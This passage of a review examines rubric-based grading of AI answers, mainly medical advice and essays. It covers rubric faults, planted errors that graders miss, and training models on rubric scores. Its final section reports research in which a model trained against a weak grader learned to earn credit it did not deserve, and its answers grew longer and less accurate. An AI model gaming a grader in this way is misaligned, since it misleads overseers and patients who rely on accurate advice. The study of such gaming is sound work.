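It is easier to list the faults a rubric can have than to find them in a particular rubric. *Hitchhikers Guide* took 60 rubrics written by human experts and introduced faults into them, one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly found none, 56.7% of the time, and it recognized 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier did better at identifying the fault, at 75.0%, but it used measurements of how each rubric had changed. Those measurements require the undamaged version, which an author with only one draft doesn't have.

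*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied an earlier version of RIFT, which lists eight faults, to HealthBench Professional. Five AI models looked for these faults in its 1,135 criteria. Each model flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements, and the models agreed poorly on which criteria had which fault, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. By majority vote, they labelled 55.9% of the criteria as aimed at the wrong target or too rigid. No doctor checked these labels, so they are more useful for choosing which criteria to reread than for estimating an error rate.

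### Splitting a criterion changes the score

Dixit and Hosseini also measured what one fault does to scores. Some HealthBench Professional criteria require "all of the following", others "at least one of the following". They split these into separate criteria, shared the points equally among the parts, and had the same AI grader mark the same replies again. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and has three parts, and a reply meets one of them:

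| Wording | Points before splitting | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| All of the following | 0 | 2 |
| At least one of the following | 6 | 2 |

The real scores moved in the predicted directions. In conversations with the affected criteria, splitting those that used "at least one" lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the model and grader. Splitting those that used "all" raised scores by 18.9 points in the one test reported. Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out, and six models kept the same order under both graders used to compare them.

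Splitting has the opposite effects on criteria that describe faults. A reply that makes one of three listed mistakes loses all 6 points before the split but only 2 after it. This explains why splitting raised most scores on MentalHealthBench, a test where more than half of the "at least one" criteria were penalties.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend separate criteria throughout. That makes sense for "all of the following", where a reply that gives the interval but not the daily limit deserves some credit. It makes less sense for real alternatives. If a doctor would accept water, rest or a cold cloth for a headache, a reply shouldn't lose points for suggesting only one. As Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge, the change in scores can't show which version is right, and only clinicians' judgments could settle that.

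### When good points hide a dangerous error

Even when each criterion in a rubric is sound, adding up the points can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one. Suppose nine criteria are worth 5 points each and a tenth takes off 10 points for a dangerous error. An answer that meets all nine but makes the error scores (45 − 10) ÷ 45 = 0.78, while a safe answer that meets six scores 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67.

This problem gets worse as the rubric gets longer. The error lowers the score by 0.22 with nine criteria but by only 0.10 with twenty, although it is just as dangerous.

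*The Hitchhikers Guide* measures this kind of compensation by calculating what share of the full score an answer keeps if it fails only the essential criterion with the least weight. For the 60 expert rubrics, the result was 0.950. This partly reflects the rubrics' length, since any rubric with twenty equally weighted criteria would give the same figure.

The same study found that 10 of the 48 rubrics it could assess tended to give heavier weights to less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential was a language model playing five personas, so some of those 10 rubrics may be weighted correctly.

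### Larger penalties, vetoes and dependencies

The simplest remedy is a larger penalty. In the example, a penalty above 15 points would put the dangerous answer below the safe one. HealthBench limits penalties to 10 points, but only the proportions matter, so lowering the value of the positive criteria would have the same effect. If the nine positive criteria were worth 1 point each, the dangerous answer would score (9 − 10) ÷ 9 = −0.11, while the safe one would still score 0.67.

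A veto goes further and gives zero to any answer that contains the error, as GAPS does for dangerous advice about lung cancer. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, also describe a training system that combines vetoes with a library of more than 10,000 criteria. A veto prevents good points from outweighing the error, but one wrong verdict can give a good answer zero. If a rubric has ten veto criteria and the grader wrongly applies each of them to 2% of safe answers, independently of the others, about 18% of safe answers will get zero (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

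Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a third approach, called GEAR, for criteria that depend on others. An answer shouldn't get full credit for its use of evidence, for example, if the facts it cites are wrong. With one prerequisite, the adjusted probability that a criterion counts as met is

p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where p is the grader's probability that the answer meets the criterion, q is the probability that it meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak link and 0.2 for a strong one. They set it to 0 when a criterion applies only under some condition, such as a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat, which should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. If there are several prerequisites, the software multiplies by one such bracket for each.

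GEAR doesn't fix the dangerous answer's score by itself, because someone first has to link the other criteria to safety. Suppose the author makes all nine of them depend on "contains no dangerous advice" and keeps the 10-point penalty. The table compares the remedies, and its last column shows the result if the grader wrongly finds the dangerous error in the safe answer.

| Rule | Dangerous answer, nine met | Safe answer, six met | Same safe answer, wrongly flagged |
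|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Penalty of 20 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weak link to safety | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Strong link to safety | −0.02 | 0.67 | −0.09 |

The rules that penalize the dangerous answer most also distort scores the most when the grader is wrong. GEAR can reduce this distortion if the grader gives probabilities. For example, if the grader assigns a 10% chance of danger to the safe answer, a strong link lowers that answer's score only from 0.67 to 0.59.

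Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain weighted sum and with hard gating, which removes a criterion's points completely if its prerequisite fails. They used each rule to calculate the reward for training two small models, then tested the trained models:

| Model and test | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HealthBench-500 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench-500 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
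| Qwen 2.5 7B, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies, perhaps because a single wrong verdict removed too much deserved credit. These results come from training, so they don't show which rule ranks finished answers more like a doctor would.

For a health chatbot, a veto makes sense for a few errors that are serious and easy to recognize, such as telling someone with stroke symptoms to wait until morning. A second grader or a doctor should confirm each veto, because a mistaken one can fail a good answer. Dependencies suit criteria that have no value on their own. For example, a clear explanation of a dose should earn credit only if the dose is correct.

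### Wording, order and separate requests

All these rules rely on the grader's verdicts, which also depend on the form of the question in each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with six criteria of different kinds. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, it matched the reference verdict 87.0% of the time. On four criteria with scales, such as helpfulness, it matched the reference mark exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that yes/no criteria are more reliable, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and factual accuracy is a different question from helpfulness.

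The sixth criterion was whether a reply was too short, too long or about right. Gemini identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A rubric author who wants to discourage padding would do better to set a word limit and have a program count the words.

Some requirements are also harder to judge consistently than others. Two graders marking the AI research assistants described in the first section disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. "Discusses the limitations critically" requires more judgment from the grader than "names two limitations of the method". The second is easier to apply, but it may reward a list with no analysis.

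If a scale always runs from "very poor" to "excellent", a grader may also favour the first or last option regardless of the text. Autorubric shuffles the options and gives each a fixed value, so "excellent" earns the same score wherever it appears. The order of the criteria can influence a verdict too, but only when the grader sees the whole rubric. Grading each criterion in a separate request prevents this, although the newer graders in the previous section were about equally accurate either way.

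Examples can help when a criterion's wording isn't enough. On the RiceChem exam answers, adding five marked answers to the request raised Gemini's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The change corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also switched shuffling, examples and voting by several graders on and off for three models, and no single combination suited all of them. A rubric's author therefore has to test the settings with the grader that will do the marking. A simple check is to word a criterion in two ways, have the grader apply both to the same 50 answers, and rewrite it if the verdicts often differ.

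## Which errors do rubrics miss?

A dangerous error can leave a rubric score almost unchanged. Farrow and colleagues begin with two answers to the same medical question, one with a safe instruction and one with a dose a hundred times too high. An AI grader using the same rubric for both gave them nearly the same score.

The paracetamol reply from the first section shows how a rubric can miss a dangerous error. It scored 0.40 on four criteria: the interval between doses, the daily limit, some other form of relief, and a penalty for an unsupported diagnosis. Suppose the chatbot had added, "A small child can safely take the same two tablets." That advice could poison a child, but the four verdicts and the score would stay the same. If the chatbot had instead given the interval as one hour, the reply would have failed the first criterion and scored −0.10.

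Adding a sentence to an answer can lower its score only if it changes the grader's verdict on a criterion. An answer that gives the interval still meets the criterion requiring it, even if the answer also says something false about children, and a criterion that penalizes a fault covers only the fault it names. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as requiring something to be present and 22.5% as requiring something to be absent. A criterion such as "no factual errors" would cover every falsehood, but the grader would have to know the facts to apply it.

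### General criteria depend on what the grader knows

Farrow and colleagues first tested this on 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from MedHallu, a collection based on the abstracts of medical papers. A language model wrote the hallucinated answers, and three strong models tried to spot them. Hallucinations that more of these models missed count as harder. Farrow and colleagues left out another 510 pairs because the correct answer referred to its own study, with phrases like "our findings". The hallucinated answers seldom did this, so a grader could have picked the correct answer by its style.

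Three graders scored the answers with three kinds of rubric. The first had 12 general criteria for every question, including three on factual accuracy. The second, from a model called OpenRubrics, had about 8 criteria per question, worded as general principles. The third, from a system called RubricHub, had about 29 per question, and most named specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC (0.5 is chance level):

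| Rubric | Pairs | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | all | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| Principles for each question | all | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| Specific facts | all | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| General | hard | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| Principles for each question | hard | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Specific facts | hard | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

The gap between the best and worst graders was 0.211 with the general rubric and 0.041 with specific facts. On hard pairs, Qwen did worse than chance with the general rubric, scoring the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse.

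GPT-4.1 depended much less on the specific facts. It even did better with the general rubric on the easy pairs (0.933 against 0.907) and the medium pairs (0.863 against 0.798). It did worst overall with principles for each question, perhaps because the general rubric included a direct question about whether the answer was accurate.

The specific rubrics separated answers mainly through criteria that check a fact, which made up 79% of the criteria for the hard pairs. When at least one of the two answers met a criterion, fact-checking criteria separated the answers about 69% of the time, and other criteria about 32%. Without the fact-checking criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Some of this may be due to length, since a rubric with about a fifth of its criteria left has fewer chances to break a tie. Removing the same number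 of criteria at random would show how much is due to length.

The specific rubrics also had an unusual advantage because RubricHub received most of the abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checked each answer against that text did almost as well as the rubrics. A doctor writing criteria for a new question rarely has such a close guide to the right answer, so a hospital would probably get worse results than those in the table.

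### Planting one error in each answer

The next experiment used existing rubrics from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and Farrow and colleagues then made copies of its answers with one error each:

1. Two models decide independently which of 13 kinds of error would fit the answer. An error goes ahead only if both agree.
2. Another model makes a small edit that introduces the error, without seeing the rubric.
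3. A program checks the size of the edit. For a wrong dose, the edit can replace at most six tokens, which are words or parts of words.
4. A further model checks that the copy contains exactly one error of the right kind, reads fluently, and could lead to a different diagnosis or treatment. A copy that fails gets one more attempt.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs, two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One copy, about a child's ear infection, recommended aspirin for pain instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected because in children aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

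The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of the pairs. They disagreed mostly about four kinds of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless urgency. In one copy, an invented study supported a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it could make the patient more likely to consent. On the other nine kinds, reviewers agreed 84% of the time and judged the error consequential in 87% of their reviews.

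### How often the score changed

Each benchmark's usual grader scored both versions of every answer separately:

| Test | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Copy with error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

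Ties were the most common result on all three. HealthBench Professional averages 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 in the HealthBench sample, so an error there has fewer chances to change a verdict.

Longer rubrics alone don't solve the problem. The original answer won 87.8% of the pairs that didn't tie on the HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria (2 to 6), but only 67.8% on those with the most (16 to 31). The longer rubrics broke more ties, but often in favor of the answer with the error, and the AUROC was about the same (0.573 and 0.597). Most of the extra criteria were unrelated to the error, so they could break a tie only if the grader judged the same content differently the second time.

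Errors were also harder to detect in answers by stronger models. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, which scored 0.185 on HealthBench, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.664. For o3, which scored 0.607, it was 0.608 when the same model planted the errors. The length of o3's answers explains over a third of the difference. The trend is weak because the comparison includes only three answer models, but if it holds, the test would become less sensitive to errors as models improve.

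### Wrong doses and wrong thresholds

The results differ greatly between kinds of error, which the overall figures don't show. In the table, the second column gives the share of reviews in which the reviewer called the error consequential. The third gives the share of HealthBench copies for which no question-specific criterion concerned the altered content. The last three columns give the paired AUROC on each test.

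| Error | Consequential | No relevant criterion | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 24% | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.531 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Needless urgency | 72% | 47% | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.512 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.535 |
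| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
| Overgeneralization | 67% | 64% | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.506 |

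(The thirteenth kind, failing to ask for missing information, had only six pairs on HealthBench.)

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong threshold, such as the wrong target blood pressure, thought it could change the patient's care. Yet the copies with these errors scored almost the same as the originals. A doctor who reads a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer will say when to call an ambulance, but it is much harder to predict every drug, dose and cut-off that an answer might mention.

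Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit, and the third column supports this. But even scores on the relevant criteria often did not reflect the error. Individually, these criteria had an AUROC of 0.609, which means that the original scored higher than the copy only about 22 percentage points more often than it scored lower.

Part of the explanation may be a broad definition of "relevant". When an answer gave a wrong dose, any criterion about the drug counted as relevant. "Recommends paracetamol" would therefore count, even though an answer can meet it with any dose. To catch a wrong dose, the rubric's author has to include the correct dose in the criterion.

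A different grader can help with some errors. On a similar set of HealthBench copies, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an AUROC of 0.780 for unsupported extra diagnoses, against 0.512 for GPT-4.1, and 0.851 against 0.686 for too little urgency. It did no better than GPT-4.1 on wrong thresholds (0.539 against 0.549).

### Adding criteria for known errors

If a rubric misses wrong doses, an obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong doses. Farrow and colleagues turned their descriptions of the 13 errors into 13 criteria, each worth −7 points, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The table shows how often the grader reported the planted error in the copies, and how often it reported the same error in their originals:

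| Error | Reported in copies | Reported in originals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Needless urgency | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Too little urgency | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Most of these criteria produced few false alarms. The exception was the criterion for failing to ask for missing information, which the grader marked as met in about 45% of the 500 original answers.

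The best result in the table is misleading, however. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 copies with real ones published after 2024. The grader still flagged 29 of them as fabricated, in one case on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it did so in 8 out of 10 cases. It apparently treated almost any specific citation as fake. The originals may have triggered few false alarms only because few of them cited a specific study.

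The general penalties also can't replace the doctors' own criteria. With HealthBench's rubrics, 72.8% of the copies with too little urgency scored below their originals, while the new penalty caught only 43.6%. For wrong doses, the new penalty did somewhat better than the rubrics (30.8% against 19.9%). Using both would make sense, but the penalties would cover only the kinds of errors someone had thought to list.

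### Checking claims against a web search

The other remedy doesn't require anyone to predict the error. Farrow and colleagues adapted SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, about 32 on average, searches Google for each one, and decides whether the results support it. They tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the rubric, excluding omissions because a missing statement can't be looked up.

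The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7% of the copies, and the checker flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported. So it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed completely. It flagged 94% of the wrong doses it had extracted as claims, and all of the invented evidence. It did less well with needless urgency, extracting the error as a claim only 64% of the time, perhaps because "go to the emergency room now" is advice and not a statement of fact.

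But the checker also flagged the original version of the text in 55.3% of the pairs. If it flags other claims at that rate, a doctor would have to review about 18 flags in an average answer. Nobody had verified o3's original answers, so some of these flags may be correct. A general web search is also a poor source for many medical details, and better sources cost more. Farrow and colleagues tried MedScore, a checker designed for medicine, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, more than they could afford to check.

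For now, searching for evidence is better suited to checking a few claims with serious consequences than to checking whole answers. For example, a hospital could use software to find every dose in an answer and compare it with a drug reference. This would be cheaper than searching for evidence on 32 claims and should produce fewer false alarms.

### Reversed sentences and irrelevant ones

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers more heavily. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as the damage increased. They used HealthBench and WildBench, a test of general requests to chatbots.

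Reversing sentences lowered the scores, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope gives the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing one sentence in ten would lower a HealthBench answer's score by about 0.04. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. They often had to involve more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

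This fits the results with planted errors. If many sentences in an answer are changed to say the opposite, some will probably contradict points the rubric asks for, while a single changed number may affect none of them. The criteria also miss an added false sentence in the same way they miss an irrelevant one. Irrelevant text isn't an error in itself, and a length correction like the one in HealthBench Professional can discourage it.

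### Planted errors and real ones

In all these tests, researchers damaged the answers on purpose, which let them compare two nearly identical versions. Real errors may be easier for a rubric to catch. A planted wrong diagnosis can leave the rest of the advice intact, but a model that actually mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably also recommend the wrong tests and fail to mention an ambulance, so it will miss several criteria at once.

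Doctors may also know which mistakes chatbots tend to make. In HealthBench Professional, the doctor who wrote the criteria had just held the conversation with the chatbot. The rubrics could therefore cover common real errors better than they cover planted errors, which another model chose without seeing the criteria.

The mix of errors is artificial as well. Invented evidence accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, far more than any other kind of error, and reviewers were least likely to consider it consequential. But the mix has little effect on the result, since excluding the four kinds of error on which the reviewers disagreed raises the AUROC only from 0.59 over all HealthBench pairs to about 0.62.

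The study used 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions, and the original answers may already have contained errors. A more realistic test would have doctors find and correct real errors in chatbot answers, then compare the scores before and after the corrections. Until someone does this, the share of real errors that rubrics miss remains unknown. The results with planted errors do show that a high score is poor evidence that the doses in an answer are right. If the score is also used as a reward in training, it can make answers more complete but less accurate.

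### False facts in fluent essays

Essay rubrics often don't mention accuracy. The DREsS rubric doesn't, and neither do the seven criteria Herbold and colleagues used to compare students' essays with ChatGPT's. If an essay on school uniforms claims that "a survey of 40,000 pupils found that uniforms cut bullying by half", the sentence could earn credit as evidence even if the writer made up the survey.

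This may be reasonable for a student who has 40 minutes to write an essay in class, because the student may not be able to check a figure and the teacher may care more about the argument. It is less reasonable for a language model, which can invent a convincing survey for any topic.

The most direct test is an old one, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), which examined two neural scoring programs, SkipFlow and MANN, using essays with false statements added. In one example, a false statement at the beginning raised SkipFlow's mark from 24 to 25 out of 30 and left MANN's at 18. When the false statement came first, about 70% of its words were among the fifth of the essay's words that most influenced the mark. The statement therefore affected the scoring, but the programs could not detect that it was false. A modern language model can recognize that the world isn't flat, but a rubric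 about structure and grammar gives it no clear reason to deduct marks for saying so.

Newer research on AI essay graders has mostly looked at faults other than false claims. According to *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), marks from ChatGPT and Llama tended to fall as language mistakes increased, while one human rater's marks rose very slightly. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system on written answers where writing skill wasn't supposed to count. Off-topic answers lost many points and repeated text usually lowered the score, but spelling mistakes had little effect until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Neither result shows how these systems would score an essay that is relevant and well written but false.

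Research on longer texts gives some reason for concern. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports a test similar to Farrow and colleagues', in which AI reviewers failed to detect flaws planted in the findings, conclusions and other parts of scientific papers. However, some of the altered conclusions were so ambiguous that human annotators disagreed about them, and a research paper is harder to check than a school essay. Farrow and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which researchers planted flaws in good answers and AI graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

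A rubric can include accuracy. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), human raters marked student essays on a scale from 1, where all the points are inaccurate, to 5, where all are accurate. On this scale, an essay with one false claim among ten would get a 4, whether the claim was a wrong date or the basis of the argument. An AI grader would also have to know which claims were false, as with the general medical criteria. Requiring a source for every statistic would make the claims easier to check only if the grader could look the sources up. Without a search, GPT-4.1 called most of the real studies fabricated.

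## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores?

When developers use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16.
2. An AI grader judges each answer by the rubric, and the software turns the verdicts into a reward.
3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which is (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
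4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four replies to the paracetamol question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the best reply has an advantage of +1.4, the worst has −1.4 and the other two have 0.

Training on rubric scores doesn't require anyone to write a perfect answer for the model to copy. But the model learns only from the grader's verdicts, so an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score. The advice in the previous section's example, to give a small child two adult tablets, is an error of this kind.

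### Criteria or a single mark as the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write criteria for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer to each question as a guide, and label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, as in the first section. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation". If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets only the essential and optional ones, it earns 1.3 ÷ 2.9, or 0.45. In the implicit version, the grader reads all the criteria and their labels and gives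 the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.

Qwen 2.5 7B trained with the implicit reward scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than when it was trained on marks from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without any criteria. The explicit reward did less well overall than the implicit one, and a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. So the best-known result for rubric rewards supports showing the grader good criteria, but it doesn't support using separate verdicts instead of one overall mark.

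In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| One mark, no criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One mark, guided by model-written criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer alone raised the trained model's score by almost as much as giving it criteria alone, so a bare mark from 1 to 10 is a weak baseline. Giving it both raised the score more. Training on the doctors' HealthBench criteria produced a score of 34.8%, about the same as training on model-written criteria based on reference answers.

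In a further test, the result was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes the trained model will make.

### Larger collections of criteria

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and ask it for criteria that explain the difference. They keep the criteria only if a grader using them picks the preferred answer. They then trained one small model to write such criteria and another to use them to choose between answers. The second model averaged 70.1 on tests of choosing the better answer, against 61.7 for the best rival of similar size. They also report gains on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, for an answer-writing model trained with this grader.

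The largest reported gain on HealthBench comes from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria for grading the answers. Several models write criteria after reading sample answers, and their lists are then merged. The medical questions average more than 30 criteria each. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B on the answers from several models that scored highest on the criteria, then ran reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 44.4 after the first stage and 69.3 after the second. Reinforcement learning alone reached 66.2. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 67.2.

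### Training a model to comment on essays

For essays, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained one model both to comment on an essay and to score it. They first needed a way to grade the comments, so they collected good and bad examples. For the good ones, they took 92 teacher comments from the official materials of ASAP, a collection of nearly 13,000 essays by American school students, and kept the best 50. Teachers often leave out suggestions for revision, so a language model rewrote the comments, people adjusted them and experts checked the results. For the bad ones, the group paired essays with comments written for a different essay on the same topic with a neighboring score, which gave 88 mismatched pairs.

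One AI agent drafted criteria and tried them on the good examples. Five others, built on models from different developers, proposed changes until their evaluations converged. After some manual editing, the rubric had 166 yes/no criteria on coverage, evidence, faithfulness to the essay and safety. In a later test, the right comment scored higher than one written for a different essay in all 88 pairs. That test is easy because the mismatched comment mentions things the student never wrote. In 43 harder pairs, each with two model-written comments of similar length and quality, the rubric's scores matched one senior evaluator's judgment 40 times.

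The model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes its comment and then a score. Its reward is

reward = share of feedback criteria met − |human score − predicted score| ÷ (0.1 × range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of one point lowers the reward by 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, twice as much as a perfect comment can add. Applying all the criteria at every step would have made training about 12 times as long as training on scores alone. The software therefore checks the comments every 30 steps and turns off the feedback reward once their average score exceeds 0.8. With this change, training took about twice as long as training on scores alone.

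| Model | Feedback criteria met | Score agreement with humans (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 69.8% | 0.334 |
| Trained on scores only | 56.1% | 0.804 |
| Trained on scores and feedback | 84.0% | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5, not trained for the task | 83.3% | 0.562 |

Training on scores alone made the comments worse. On one essay task, the share of criteria the comments met rose from 64% to 70% and then fell to 43%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first used its comments to work out the score and later learned to predict the score without them. Han and colleagues had found that including a score in the prompt improves feedback, but rewarding accurate scores evidently doesn't. The feedback reward repaired the comments and left scoring accuracy almost unchanged. Over the full test, QWK was 0.803 with it and 0.802 without it, close to the 0.805 that Jin and colleagues cite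 for a single human rater.

The final test used the same 166 criteria as training but a different grader (GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The teachers' original comments, before they were rewritten, met only 69.4% of the criteria, about the same share as the untrained model's. Either the model now comments better than those teachers did, or the criteria favor the fuller style of the rewritten examples. Jin and colleagues don't report whether experts preferred the trained model's own comments or whether students revised better with them.

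### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, provides the clearest evidence of models gaining points without improving. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions using RubricHub criteria. A weak grader, GPT-4o mini, scored one version during training, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers by the same criteria.

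At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how much of the credit the model earned on newly met criteria was rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off.

The errors fall into three groups of similar size. For the paracetamol question, they might look like this:

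| Grader's error | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | Gives the interval and the daily limit | Only the interval |
| Reads in something unstated | Explains that too much can damage the liver | "Don't take too much" |
| Accepts something on the same topic | Gives a limit of eight tablets a day | "Follow the dose on the packet" |

Training a model on a grader's scores makes the grader's errors more common than an ordinary check would suggest. On ordinary answers, a grader that misjudges one criterion in ten does so more or less by chance. But training makes any phrase that wins undeserved credit more likely, so the model produces more and more of the answers that the grader misjudges. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4.1's agreement with doctors on HealthBench how well it would agree with them about answers from a model trained on its verdicts.

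### More complete and less accurate

A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric. Without it, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, both on the RubricHub questions and on HealthBench, which the model had not seen in training:

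| Quality | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The criteria probably explain much of this. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain. The model met 27.6% of these criteria before training and 42.5% after. It met 51.6% of the criteria about errors and other things to avoid before training and 49.6% after. Its answers to the RubricHub questions grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the model met more of the criteria about content, its answers also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that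 were false stayed about the same, so the increase may have come from making more claims overall.

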